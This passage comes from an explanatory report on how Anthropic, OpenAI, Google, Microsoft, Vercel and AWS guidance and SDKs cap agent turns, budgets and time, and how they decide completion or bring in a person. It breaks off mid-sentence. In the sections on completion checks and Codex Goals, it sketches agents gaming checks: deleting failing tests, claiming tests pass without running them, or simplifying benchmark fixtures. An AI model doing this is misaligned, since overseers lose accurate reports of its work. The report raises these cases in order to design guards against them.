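# Iteration limits and human-intervention triggers in AI developers' guidance for building agents

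## How an agent runs and where the guidance is published

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal and chooses its own next step. A tool is any function that the surrounding software can run for the model, such as a web search, a shell command or a refund. Because the model chooses the steps, nobody knows beforehand how many there will be. Whoever builds the agent must therefore decide when it should stop and when a person should take over. The companies that sell the models publish advice on both points and build some of it into the software they supply. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish the most complete guidance. Google, Microsoft and Amazon cover some of the same topics.

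Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, uses "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and "workflow" for those that follow a path written in code. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly excludes simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers because the model in them does not control what happens next. An agent needs a rule for stopping because, unlike most workflows, it has no fixed last step.

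### The loop

Both companies offer a software development kit (SDK), a code library for building agents on their models. Anthropic sets out the working of its own in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*:

1. The software sends the model the person's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation.
2. The model responds with text, with requests to use tools, or with both.
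3. The software runs the tools and sends the results back to the model.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.
5. When the model responds without requesting a tool, the loop ends. The software returns that last response with a record of the cost and of the tokens used (tokens are the small chunks of text in which models read and write).

The model never acts on a file or a server directly, but outputs requests that the software carries out. This makes limits possible, because the software can block a request before acting on it, and can count the passes through the loop and stop before starting another. The loop in OpenAI's Agents SDK is nearly identical, except that an agent can also pass the work to another agent, after which the loop continues. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the documentation for that SDK, the loop ends when the model produces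 text of the type the builder asked for and makes no tool calls.

Anthropic illustrates the loop with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", which refers to a code file. In turn 1 the model runs the tests, and three fail. In turn 2 it reads auth.ts and the file that contains the tests. In turn 3 it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In turn 4 it reports the fix in plain text, and the loop ends because this response contains no tool call.

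Turn 3 contained two actions, an edit and a test run, so a limit on turns is not a limit on actions. Anthropic notes that a cap of two turns would have stopped this job before the edit, leaving the builder with a diagnosis but no repair. The cap counts only turns with tool calls, so a cap of three would have been enough. This case is easy because the tests show whether the repair worked. A request like "improve this codebase" has no such check, and Anthropic warns that open-ended requests like this can run long.

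### What "turn" means

The count of four depends on what a turn is, and the developers use the word in more than one way, sometimes on a single page. In Anthropic's SDK documentation, a turn is one round trip in which the model responds, the tools run, and the results come back. A note on the same page describes streaming input, a mode in which a person can send further messages while the agent is working. If a message is still waiting when the agent reaches its cap, the software starts "a new turn" for it and the count of turns starts over "for that turn". In the note, "a new turn" means a larger unit made up of the round trips that the page elsewhere calls turns.

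*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, uses "turn" in the wide sense. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, whether it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The auth.ts job, which the SDK counts as four turns, would be a single turn in the study.

OpenAI has the same split in how it uses the word "turn". In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) treats everything from the user's input to the agent's reply as one turn, in which an agent could make hundreds of tool calls. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the `max_turns` setting limits passes through the loop, but the page that explains the setting, *Running agents*, describes a whole run as "a single logical turn" of a conversation. A guide with the same title on OpenAI's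 developer site equates one run with "one application-level turn" and then lists "max-turn limits" among the ways a run can fail. For the newer Agents API, in which OpenAI hosts the loop itself, OpenAI defines a turn as "one cycle of work within a session".

A builder who reads "ten turns" as ten exchanges with a person, when the software counts ten round trips, will see agents stop partway through their first task. From here on, a turn is one round trip, in which the model responds and any tools it called return their results. The final text-only response also counts as a turn. A run is everything from a person's input until the agent stops, so the durations that Anthropic's study gives for "turns" are durations of runs.

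### How a run ends or pauses

When an agent stops producing output, it may have finished, the software may have cut it off, it may be waiting for permission, or it may have handed the work to a person. These cases look much alike on a screen, but the builder's code needs to handle each one differently.

A run finishes when the model responds without a tool call. Anthropic's SDK then labels the result "success", which describes how the loop ended more accurately than it describes the work. OpenAI warns in its Agents API documentation that a run can complete even if one of its tools failed, and that an idle session does not by itself mean success. Bolin adds that the last message may be a follow-up question to the user, in which case the run has ended but the task is unfinished.

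A run can also be cut off, meaning that the software ends it when the model would have continued. Anthropic's SDK then returns a result with no final text and an error label that identifies the limit, such as turns or spending. The result includes the session identifier, so the builder can raise the limit and resume. API failures and cancelled requests have a separate error label. OpenAI's SDK raises an exception, an error signal that halts the program unless the builder has written code to handle it. Builders can replace the exception with a prepared message, and OpenAI's sample reads "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." This is kinder to the user, but the apology appears where the answer would normally be, so code that checks only whether there is an answer will treat the cut-off run as finished.

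When a run pauses for approval, the software holds back an action the model has requested until someone decides whether to allow it. According to OpenAI's *Results and state*, the application then has the tool calls awaiting a decision and a saved snapshot of the run, but usually no final answer. Once a person has approved or rejected the calls, the run continues from the snapshot. OpenAI tells developers to treat this as the same run continuing, because starting a new one would disrupt the turn count and the history. A rejection does not necessarily end the run. In Anthropic's SDK, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

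A handover transfers control of the task to a person, who then decides what happens next. In OpenAI's description, a customer service agent passes the case to a human representative; a coding agent returns control to its user. An approval differs in that the person only decides whether to allow one action, and the agent keeps control of the task.

The terms are also ambiguous. In OpenAI's SDK, a "handoff" is a transfer from one agent to another, in which the run continues and no person is involved. But OpenAI's guide also uses "hand-off" to mean sending a customer's ticket to a human. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a longer guide for businesses, gives "pause here for human review" as an example of a stopping condition, so the term covers both pausing a run and ending it.

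The SDKs have clear signals for cut-offs and approvals, but a handover is harder to detect. Anthropic's SDK has no result label for one. The model can ask the user a question through a dedicated tool and then continue, or it can end with a message explaining that it is stuck. In the second case the loop has ended normally and the label is "success", so a builder who wants to know how often an agent gives up will have to record it some other way.

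### Why builders want limits

The most obvious reason is cost. Every turn is another call to the model, and each call includes the conversation so far. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data an agent sends therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. If each turn adds *k* tokens, and the fixed instructions at the start are ignored, the *n*th call sends *nk* tokens and a run of *N* turns sends *kN*(*N* + 1)/2. Ten turns send 55*k* tokens and twenty send 210*k*, almost four times as many. Providers reduce the computation by caching. If a prompt begins exactly as the previous one did, the provider can reuse the earlier computation, and the work of running the model then grows roughly in proportion to the conversation's length. Any change near the start of the prompt, such as a different set of tools, loses this saving.

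Running an agent longer does not reliably produce better results, either. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists agents without iteration limits among its "anti-patterns", saying that runaway loops use tokens and time without improving the output.

Errors also compound, which Anthropic lists alongside cost as a drawback of autonomy. If the model misreads a file in turn 2, the edit in turn 3 rests on the misreading. As a rough illustration, if every turn had an independent 1% chance of an unrepaired mistake, a 50-turn run would have about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes. Real agents can do better because a failing test or an error message lets the model correct itself, so the problem is worst in work that has no tests. Schluntz and Zhang call it "crucial" that agents get such "ground truth" from their environment at each step.

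The amount of text a model can take in at once is called its context window. When a long conversation nears that size, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive the summary, so a request to "ask me before you delete anything", typed at the start, could be lost halfway through the job. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the SDK sends again with every request. A limit that the software enforces applies whether or not the instruction is still in the context window.

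An agent's actions can also do harm. Bolin observes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. Other agents cancel orders or move money. A cap on turns does little to prevent such harm, because an agent can delete a database in one turn. OpenAI accordingly names two triggers for bringing in a person, repeated failure and high-risk action, and only the first involves counting.

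### The documents and how far they bind

The guidance comes in three kinds of document, and they differ a good deal in force.

General guides explain and advise, but a builder can ignore them without any software behaving differently. Anthropic dates *Building effective agents* to 19 December 2024 in the index of its engineering posts. The company has edited the text since, because it now mentions Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not exist in 2024. The passage on stopping conditions still has the wording that the programmer Simon Willison quoted a day after the guide appeared, in a post also titled *Building effective agents*. OpenAI's practical guide dates from April 2025 and shows fewer signs of updating, since it still gives o1 and o3-mini as examples of "advanced models". Anthropic's guide for businesses has no date, but it cites a feature that the company announced in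 October 2025, so it must be later than that. The advice on limits in these guides does not depend on any particular model, so the outdated model names matter little here.

SDK documentation describes code that runs, and the defaults in that code take effect unless the builder changes them. They therefore have more practical effect than any guide, even on agents whose builders never read the documentation. By default, Anthropic's SDK sets no cap on turns or spending, but it denies the model's requests for tools that need permission if the builder has supplied no way of approving them. The companies maintain these pages. For example, Anthropic specifies the version of Claude Code that certain budget rules require, and the sample code for OpenAI's Agents API calls GPT-6 Astra, a recent model.

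A default applies only in the product it belongs to. OpenAI compares three ways to run an agent on its models: the Agents API, where OpenAI runs the loop; the Agents SDK, which runs inside the builder's own application; and the Responses API, which builders can use to call models directly or build an agent from scratch. A builder who writes the loop from scratch does not get the SDK's turn limit and has to add one.

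Product manuals cover finished coding agents, chiefly Claude Code and Codex, and are mostly for people using an agent that somebody else built. The settings they describe affect users much as SDK defaults affect builders. For example, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action until the user changes that setting, as Anthropic notes in its usage study. Tips for users appear alongside the manuals and are only advice. Anthropic published its best practices for Claude Code on 18 April 2025. In 2026 it added *Loop engineering*, which covers loops that run until the agent reaches a goal or a maximum number of turns. Anthropic's manual and SDK documentation are hard to separate, because the SDK runs the same loop as Claude Code and the company documents both on one site.

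## Caps on turns, tokens, time and money

A cap ends a run once the agent has used a set number of turns or tokens, or a set amount of time or money, whether or not it has finished the task. Caps are the simplest stopping condition to build because they don't require assessing the agent's work. The general guides recommend them only briefly. Schluntz and Zhang describe a maximum number of iterations as a common way "to maintain control", and OpenAI's practical guide lists a maximum number of turns among the exit conditions for the loop. Neither guide suggests a number, so many builders will first see a specific limit in the SDK they use.

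### The defaults

OpenAI's Agents SDK stops a run after 10 turns unless the builder sets another limit. In its guide to the JavaScript version, OpenAI calls this setting a "safety limit". Builders can also turn the cap off, by setting `max_turns` to `None` in the Python SDK from version 0.16.0 or by using `null` in the JavaScript SDK. The releases that added this option kept the default of 10 turns but changed the default model from gpt-4.1 to gpt-5.4-mini.

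Anthropic's SDK has no default cap on turns or spending. Anthropic considers this fine for well-scoped tasks but calls setting a budget "a good default for production agents", meaning that builders should make a habit of it.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) allows 500 model calls per run by default, according to Google's *Runtime Configuration*. Setting the cap to zero or a negative number removes it, which Google does not recommend for production. A builder who instead sets it to the largest integer the programming language can hold will get an error.

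Microsoft's post on the design of its Agent Framework suggests controlling the loop by restricting tools, requiring approvals and compacting long conversations. It gives no iteration cap, and its sample loop runs until the model is done. Microsoft.Extensions.AI, a .NET library, has a component that runs a tool-calling loop, probably with a current default cap of 40 iterations per request. Microsoft's *FunctionInvokingChatClientTests.cs*, a file of automated tests for that component, checks for this default. Microsoft's *FunctionInvokingChatClient.cs*, a copy of the component's code, has no default limit, but it also lacks a setting that the tests refer to, so it is probably older. The post does not connect Agent Framework to the 40-iteration cap, so a builder who uses the framework would need to check which cap applies.

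For an outside comparison, the web-hosting company Vercel publishes an AI SDK that works with several developers' models. According to Vercel's *Loop Control*, the standard agent class, `ToolLoopAgent`, has a default limit of 20 steps, while another class, `WorkflowAgent`, has none. Strands Agents, an SDK from AWS, offers caps on turns and tokens but applies none unless the builder sets them. This is surprising because AWS lists agents without iteration limits among its anti-patterns.

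The last column of the table uses the auth.ts repair from the previous section, in which the model called tools in three turns and reported the result in a fourth.

| SDK | Default cap | What the cap counts | Smallest cap under which the auth.ts job finishes and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 | Calls to the model | 4 |
| Anthropic Claude Agent SDK | None | Turns with tool calls | 3 |
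| Google ADK | 500 | Calls to the model | 4 |
| Microsoft.Extensions.AI | 40 (probably) | Rounds of tool calls | 3 |
| Vercel AI SDK, `ToolLoopAgent` | 20 | Steps, each with one call to the model | 4 |
| Strands Agents | None | Calls to the model | 4 |

Google's default cap is fifty times OpenAI's. Caps in the documentation's sample code vary even more, from 3 in an OpenAI example about analysing a transcript to 1,000 in a Google example for voice agents. Anthropic's sample agent for fixing tests has a cap of 30. These developers explain why a cap is useful (Vercel, for example, mentions runaway loops and their cost), but none explains why it chose its particular number.

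### Why equal numbers differ

OpenAI and Anthropic count turns differently. OpenAI's *Runner*, the reference page for the part of the SDK that runs the loop, defines a turn as one call to the model, including any tool calls that follow from it. The final text answer therefore counts as a turn. Anthropic's cap counts only turns in which the model uses tools.

Suppose a builder caps the auth.ts job at three in both SDKs. Under Anthropic's rule, the three tool-using turns fit within the cap, Claude writes its report, and the run succeeds. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent also runs the tests, edits the file and sees all the tests pass, but reporting the repair would take a fourth call. The SDK therefore raises an exception, and the application receives an error even though the repaired file is on the disk. OpenAI's default cap of 10 allows nine rounds of tool use and an answer. The one-call difference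 hardly matters with a cap of 500, but it can determine whether a run succeeds when the cap is small.

Microsoft's component behaves like Anthropic's SDK, at least in what appears to be an older copy of its code. The comment above the setting says the number "includes the initial request", which suggests OpenAI's rule. But with a cap of three, the loop below it allows three rounds of tool calls and then a fourth call to the model. A builder who depends on a small cap would do well to test it on a short job.

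In OpenAI's SDK, a handoff continues the same loop, so both agents share one turn limit. When one agent calls another as a tool, however, all of the second agent's work counts as part of one of the first agent's turns, because OpenAI's definition of a turn includes tool calls. The second agent therefore needs its own limit.

Claude can also delegate work to subagents, which are separate agents with fresh conversations. Anthropic counts their spending toward the parent's budget. Once spending reaches the cap, new subagents fail to start, with the message "Budget limit reached", and the software stops any still running in the background. This enforcement requires Claude Code version 2.1.217 or later. Anthropic gives no equivalent rule for the turn cap. The parent receives a subagent's final response as the result of a tool call, which suggests the parent's count rises by one turn however long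 the subagent worked. The budget is therefore the safer cap for agents that delegate heavily.

Messages that arrive during a run can also take an agent past the intended total. If a message is waiting when an agent built on Anthropic's SDK reaches its turn cap, the count starts again for that message. With one message waiting, an agent with a cap of 30 could therefore take 60 tool-using turns. In Vercel's experimental "steering" feature, by contrast, a message that is waiting when the model finishes keeps the loop going for another step, but the cap still applies. If the cap ends the loop first, the software reports the message as undelivered, and the application can send it again as a new request.

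A cap also usually covers only one run or call. In Strands Agents, for example, the counters start from zero each time the application invokes the agent. If a program automatically restarts the agent after it reaches a cap, the job as a whole still has no limit. A builder who wants to limit the whole job has to keep a separate total.

### What the turns cost

A turn is a poor measure of cost because later turns send more text than earlier ones. Suppose an agent begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and every turn adds 2,000 tokens of model output and tool results. The first call sends 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000, and the *n*th 10,000 + 2,000(*n* − 1). Over *n* turns, the total input is

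10,000*n* + 2,000*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

For 10 turns, this gives 100,000 + 90,000 = 190,000 tokens. For 50 turns, it gives 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2,950,000 tokens, more than 15 times as many for five times the turns. The table uses the rate in Vercel's sample budget code, one cent per 1,000 input tokens, and leaves out the separate charge for output.

| Turns | Total input tokens | Cost at $0.01 per 1,000 |
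|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $1.90 |
| 20 | 580,000 | $5.80 |
| 50 | 2,950,000 | $29.50 |
| 500 | 254,500,000 | $2,545.00 |

The last row corresponds to Google's default cap. A real run is unlikely to cost that much, because the 500th call alone would contain 1,008,000 tokens, and the builder would need to shorten the conversation well before then.

Caching lowers the bill. In the 50-turn run, only 108,000 tokens are new, 10,000 in the first call and 2,000 in each of the other 49. The remaining 2,842,000 repeat text from earlier calls. If the provider recognises all of the repeated text and charges a tenth of the normal price for it (an assumption for this example, since prices differ), the 50-turn run costs about $3.92 instead of $29.50, and the 10-turn run costs about $0.44 instead of $1.90. The longer run still costs almost nine times as much as the shorter one. The cost of the repeated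 text also still grows with the square of the number of turns, so a long enough run will be expensive even with caching.

Compaction, which replaces older conversation with a summary, can keep calls from growing with every turn. Anthropic's SDK compacts automatically. Vercel leaves the decision to the builder, and its sample code removes old material once the conversation passes an estimated 100,000 tokens. If such a method held every call to 100,000 tokens, 500 turns would send at most 50 million tokens, about a fifth of the figure in the table, and each further turn would add at most another 100,000. Compaction risks losing early instructions. It also costs money, because the model has to write the summary and the next call loses part of the caching discount when the summary replaces text that the provider had cached.

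Dividing the work among subagents can also save tokens. Few jobs split neatly, but suppose the 50-turn job splits into five parts of 10 turns each. Five subagents that each start with 10,000 tokens would send 5 × 190,000 = 950,000 tokens. The main agent's six calls, five to delegate and one to report, would add 90,000. The total is 1,040,000 tokens, roughly a third of what the single conversation needs, although the number of calls to the model rises from 50 to 56. A cap on calls would therefore count the subagent design as the longer one, even though it is cheaper.

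The cost per turn also depends on what the agent does, so two runs of 20 turns can cost very different amounts. Anthropic notes that reading a big file can use thousands of tokens in a single turn, and its SDK has an effort setting that changes how many tokens the model uses for reasoning.

### Budgets and time limits

In Anthropic's SDK, builders can cap spending directly by setting `max_budget_usd` to an amount in dollars. The `usage` field in the result covers only the main agent, so builders need a different field to see what the subagents used. After a session crash, the cost fields may contain zeros. A program that adds up these fields to enforce a monthly limit could undercount in both cases.

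Strands Agents has two settings that cap tokens. One limits the tokens the model generates over the whole run, and the other limits input and output tokens together, a total that grows faster than the conversation does. AWS describes both as soft caps. The software checks them only between turns, so one very long response can take the run past its budget before the agent stops. If the run reaches several limits at once, the software reports the turn limit first.

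Vercel's built-in stopping conditions don't include a budget, but builders can write their own. Its sample adds up the input and output tokens from every step, multiplies each total by its price, and stops the loop when the estimated cost passes $0.50. The builder must keep the prices up to date. Builders can also combine conditions, such as a 50-step cap and a $0.50 budget, and the loop stops when any of them is met.

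The run options in OpenAI's guide to its JavaScript SDK include the turn cap but no budget. However, an organisation can set a hard monthly spending limit for itself or for a single project, according to the 22 July entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*. Once spending reaches the limit, further requests return a 429 error. The customer can also ask for alerts before this happens. The limit protects the customer from an unlimited bill, but it is poorly suited to controlling one agent, because a runaway agent could use up a project's monthly allowance and cause every other agent in the project to fail too.

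Time limits receive the least attention. The documentation discussed here gives no default time limit for a run in any of the SDKs in the table, but builders can make one from the cancellation features. An application can give Strands Agents a signal that fires after a set time (five seconds in the sample code), and the agent then stops at its next checkpoint and labels the result "cancelled". OpenAI's JavaScript SDK accepts the same type of signal, and its Python SDK has a separate timeout for individual tools. A time limit covers the case where a tool is waiting for a server that never answers. The other caps miss this failure because the agent uses no further turns or tokens while it waits.

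### What happens at the cap

OpenAI's SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` exception at the turn cap. Builders can replace the exception with a fallback answer and keep that answer out of the conversation history, which prevents a message such as "I couldn't finish" from later appearing in the model's input as its own earlier output.

Recovering the unfinished work can be difficult. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer reported being unable to retrieve the last tool result after the exception, although the agent seemed to have completed some of the work. Catching the exception and trying one more round produced the same exception. This is one person's report, and the cause may lie in that developer's code. OpenAI notes that an error can include the current state of the run, at least in the JavaScript SDK. Builders of long-running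 agents should still save important results as the agent produces them rather than rely on the final answer.

Anthropic's SDK labels the result `error_max_turns` or `error_max_budget_usd` when an agent reaches one of the two caps. For a single request, the SDK delivers the labelled result and then raises an error, so a program without error handling will crash after receiving the result. A session with streaming input stays open, and the application can keep sending messages.

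Microsoft's component gives the least warning when an agent reaches the cap. In what appears to be an older copy of the code, the component returns the model's latest response without an error. If that response contains a request to use a tool, the component never carries it out, so an application that expects an answer may receive only a request for one more search. After failed tool calls, the same code gives the model one more chance to answer, without tools. It does not do this at the cap, though a builder could add something similar.

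Vercel logs a warning if its default cap of 20 steps stops a loop that could otherwise have continued. The warning is for people who may not know that a cap exists, so builders who set one themselves don't get it, even if they choose 20. Google's configuration guide gives a limit of 500 but doesn't specify what the application receives when a run reaches it.

Codex does more than the SDKs. A user can give Codex a Goal, a lasting objective that it pursues until it meets a condition or hits a limit. A Goal can have a budget, and OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a separate "budget-limited" state for a Goal that has used its budget up. Codex should then stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any blockers, and identify the next useful step. OpenAI stresses that reaching the budget does not count as completing the objective. The model can mark a Goal complete if the evidence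 supports it, but only the user or the system can move a Goal into or out of the budget-limited state.

This is more useful to the user than an error label, because a person who returns to an unfinished job wants to know what the agent tried and what remains. The agent can easily write that down while the conversation is still in its context window. Writing the summary uses tokens, so a builder who copies the idea should start it slightly before the true limit. In the auth.ts job, for example, an agent cut off after two turns could at least report which three tests failed and which file it was about to edit.

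Even so, a summary helps only if somebody reads it. Codex writes its summary in the user's thread, but an SDK has no record of who is responsible for an agent that runs overnight on a server. None of the SDKs described here contacts a person when a run reaches its cap. They raise an exception, return a label or write to a log, and the builder has to turn that into an email, a support ticket or a message on a screen. OpenAI's practical guide recommends human intervention when an agent exceeds a limit on retries or actions, but the default exception in OpenAI's SDK goes only to the program. OpenAI's spending alerts do notify the customer, but they apply to the account rather than to a particular task.

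### The case against fixed counts

The main objection to a fixed count is that tasks differ in length and nobody knows the length in advance. Anthropic says a quick question may need one or two turns, while restructuring a module and updating its tests can involve dozens of tool calls over many turns. OpenAI's default of 10 turns would easily allow the auth.ts repair but would probably cut off the restructuring partway through, even if the agent were making good progress.

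A turn cap can also stop a stuck agent too late, because it counts repeated turns the same as useful ones. If a task should take four turns and the agent starts repeating a failed command in turn 3, a cap of 20 lets it repeat that command for most of the run. Under Google's default, it could repeat the command hundreds of times.

A cap can cause harm by stopping work partway through. In the auth.ts example, the model edited the file and reran the tests in the same turn. If it had left the tests for the next turn, a cap could have stopped it before they ran, leaving an untested edit in the code. A cap could also stop an agent that has moved only half the records in a database. Strands Agents reduces one form of this risk by letting every tool from the previous turn finish before the cap takes effect, so the agent can resume the conversation, but it does not reverse anything the tools have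 done. Work that must happen completely or not at all should go into a single tool, so that no cap can split it.

The usual reply is that a cap is only a backstop. The agent should normally stop because it has finished or because a more informed rule has detected that it is stuck. The cap is there in case those fail, so it matters little that a counter is crude. Vercel's description of its 20-step default as protection against runaway loops fits this view, as does Anthropic's comment beside the 30-turn cap in its sample code, "Prevent runaway sessions".

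This reply is convincing when the cap is well above what ordinary tasks need. Google's 500 clearly is for most purposes, but OpenAI's 10 is not, at least for coding or research, where a successful run can easily need more turns. A cap of 10 restricts ordinary work in those areas, and a builder who has never looked at the setting may conclude that the model is not capable of the task. But a higher cap lets a stuck agent waste more money, so no single number answers both the objection about hard tasks and the objection about stuck agents. Builders can reduce this conflict by setting a high cap on turns, which allows for difficult work, and a separate cap on spending, set at the most they would willingly pay for the task.

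OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Vercel report no experiments alongside their defaults on how raising or lowering a cap affects an agent's success. Anthropic reports none alongside its advice to set a budget. The figures of 10, 20, 40 and 500 are best read as conventions.

Builders can collect this evidence for their own agents by running a sample of real tasks under a generous cap and recording how many turns the successful runs took. Anthropic's SDK makes this fairly easy because every result includes the number of turns, even when the run hit a limit. If nearly all the successes came within 15 turns, a cap of 30 would lose very few of them. If successes kept appearing right up to the test cap, that cap was too low to show how many turns the tasks need. Some of the runs that hit the cap might have succeeded with more turns, and resuming a few of them with a higher limit would show whether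 the agent was close to finishing or making no progress. Builders would need to repeat the test after changing the model or the tools, since either can alter how many turns a task takes.

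## Deciding that the work is finished

A completion condition, unlike a cap, ends a run because the work is done, so the builder has to choose what determines that. It can be the model doing the work, a separate model that evaluates the work, or a deterministic check, which is a program that applies fixed rules, such as a test suite.

By default, the model doing the work decides when it is finished, since the run ends when it stops requesting tools, as Claude did in turn 4 of the auth.ts repair. A builder could instead show the conversation to a second model and ask whether the tests pass. Or a script could run the tests after Claude stops and have Claude continue if any fail.

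Each judge has a weakness. The working model may be wrong about its work or may never have checked it. A second model may accept the working model's false claims. A script doesn't rely on what the model wrote, but it checks only what its author thought to check. If Claude had deleted the three failing tests instead of repairing the code, a script that ran the remaining tests would have reported success.

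### Anthropic's four types of loop

In *Loop engineering*, Anthropic sorts the ways of running Claude Code by what starts and stops them:

| Type of loop | What starts it | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A person's prompt | Claude judges that it has finished or needs more context |
| Goal-based (`/goal`) | A person's prompt | Claude achieves the goal or reaches a maximum number of turns |
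| Time-based (`/loop`, `/schedule`) | A time interval | The user cancels it, or the work is complete (a queue is empty, for example) |
| Proactive | An event or a schedule, with no person present | Each task stops when it meets its goal, but the routine runs until someone turns it off |

In a turn-based loop, a person checks each result and writes the next prompt, so if Claude stops before the work is finished, the person finds out at the next check. Anthropic suggests writing those checks into an instruction file for Claude. In its example for a web page, Claude opens the page in a browser, clicks the new button, confirms that it works and looks for error messages. If any step fails, Claude fixes the problem and starts the checks again. These checks give Claude better evidence, but Claude still decides whether the work is finished.

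In the other types, the user gives up more control. With a goal, the user hands over the decision to stop, and in a proactive loop they hand over the prompt too. Anthropic's example of a proactive loop is a routine with no end point that looks for new bug reports every hour and works each time until it has dealt with every one it found.

### Claude Code's `/goal`

A user starts a goal by typing `/goal` followed by a condition. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* gives the example "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean". Linting automatically checks code for common faults. The condition also serves as Claude's first instruction.

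Each time Claude tries to stop, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which is Anthropic's Haiku by default when the user connects through Anthropic's API. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. If the condition is not yet met, Claude goes back to work and uses the reason as guidance. If it is met, Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. If the evaluator judges that Claude can never meet the condition, Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure. Claude Code postpones the evaluation while a subagent or background command is still running.

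The evaluator cannot run commands or open files, so Anthropic tells users to write conditions that Claude's output can show have been met. A good condition includes a measurable end state, the check that proves it, and anything that must not change along the way, such as other test files.

Even when the condition is that a test suite passes, a model decides whether it has been met by reading about the tests rather than running them. The evaluator has to detect that test output is missing if Claude writes that everything passes without having run the tests, and that the results are out of date if Claude edits a file after the last run.

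The turn limit also depends on the evaluator. A user sets it by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Claude reports its progress against the clause, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether Claude has reached the limit. "Turn" is used in its wide sense here, so 20 turns could contain hundreds of round trips. The clause is a much looser limit than the SDKs' caps, which rely on a count kept by the software.

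`/goal` is a ready-made version of a Stop hook, a check that Claude Code runs whenever Claude finishes responding. Users can also write their own. According to Anthropic, a command hook runs a script, a prompt hook asks a model a question, and an agent hook starts a subagent that can read files and run commands before it decides. An agent hook can therefore test the code, but Anthropic labels agent hooks experimental and recommends command hooks for production. Claude Code overrides any Stop hook that sends Claude back eight times in a row without a tool call in between, then prints a warning and ends the run. Users can raise this limit.

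Anthropic offers a similar arrangement for agents it hosts, described in *Define outcomes*. The builder writes a rubric, and a grader with its own context window scores the agent's output against each criterion. Anthropic recommends criteria like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". The grader can return the work up to three times by default, and the builder can raise this limit to 20. The limit is a setting rather than a written instruction that a model has to interpret. The result has separate labels for meeting the rubric and for running out of attempts, so the builder's code can tell finished work from unfinished.

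### Codex Goals

In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) reported on 30 April that Codex had gained its own `/goal` command in version 0.128.0. Willison describes it as OpenAI's version of the "Ralph loop", in which a script keeps sending an agent back to work.

Codex stores the Goal as part of the thread, which is one conversation together with its files, commands and results. The Goal therefore remains in place from one stretch of work to the next but does not apply to other threads. OpenAI uses the text of the Goal as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria.

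When Codex finishes a stretch of work, OpenAI's software starts another only if the Goal is active and within budget, the thread is idle, and no message from the user is waiting. Planning alone does not trigger a continuation. If Codex makes no tool call during a continuation, the software suppresses the next one "so Codex does not spin". An agent that only writes text gathers no new evidence, so another round would probably go the same way. Codex applies this rule after one such continuation, while Claude Code allows several. Neither product's rule catches an agent that keeps repeating the same failing command, because each repetition is a tool call.

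Before marking a Goal complete, Codex is instructed to audit the work by comparing the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. OpenAI says Codex should not mark a Goal complete just because it believes the work is probably done. Codex carries out the audit itself, and OpenAI describes no separate evaluator. Willison found that the feature seems to work mainly through two prompts that the software inserts at the end of a stretch of work. If so, the software tells the model to do the audit but does not enforce it.

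The user's wording therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI lists six parts of a good Goal and gives an example in which the aim is to bring the p95 latency (the time within which 95% of requests finish) of an online shop's checkout below 120 milliseconds.

| Part | What it defines | In the checkout example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What should be true at the end | p95 latency below 120 ms |
| Verification surface | The evidence that proves it | The checkout benchmark |
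| Constraints | What must not get worse | The correctness tests still pass |
| Boundaries | What Codex may use | The checkout service, benchmark fixtures (its prepared data) and related tests |
| Iteration policy | How Codex chooses its next attempt | Record the change, the benchmark result and the next best experiment |
| Blocked stop condition | When to give up and report | The benchmark cannot run, or no valid path remains |

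If the Goal is to reduce latency from 180 ms to 120 ms and Codex reaches 135 ms, it has made three-quarters of the required improvement, but the Goal is not complete. Codex should record what worked and try the next experiment.

If latency falls below 120 ms but some correctness tests fail, the Goal is not complete, because a faster checkout that charges the wrong amount is worse than a slow one. Codex should repair the fault, or undo the change that caused it and find another way to reduce latency. It must then rerun the benchmark, since the repair may have slowed the checkout. The benchmark and test results must come from the same version of the code to show that both conditions hold.

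If the benchmark will not run, Codex has no evidence of whether it made the checkout much faster. OpenAI requires it to report the obstacle and not claim success.

The Goal in the example lets Codex use the benchmark fixtures and tests that will be used to evaluate its work, but does not specify whether Codex may edit them. Simpler fixtures would lower the measured latency without helping customers. A user could address this by adding that Codex must not change the fixtures or tests. Benchmark results also vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps trying could get one lucky result of 119 ms. OpenAI advises users to specify how to handle an unreliable benchmark, for example by requiring several results below the target.

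### Stopping when the answer stops changing

Many tasks have no benchmark. One alternative is to stop when further work no longer changes the result, which Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested on a pair of agents. A writer drafts an answer, a critic comments on it, and the writer revises. The software converts each draft into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far the new vector *e*<sub>t</sub> is from the previous one:

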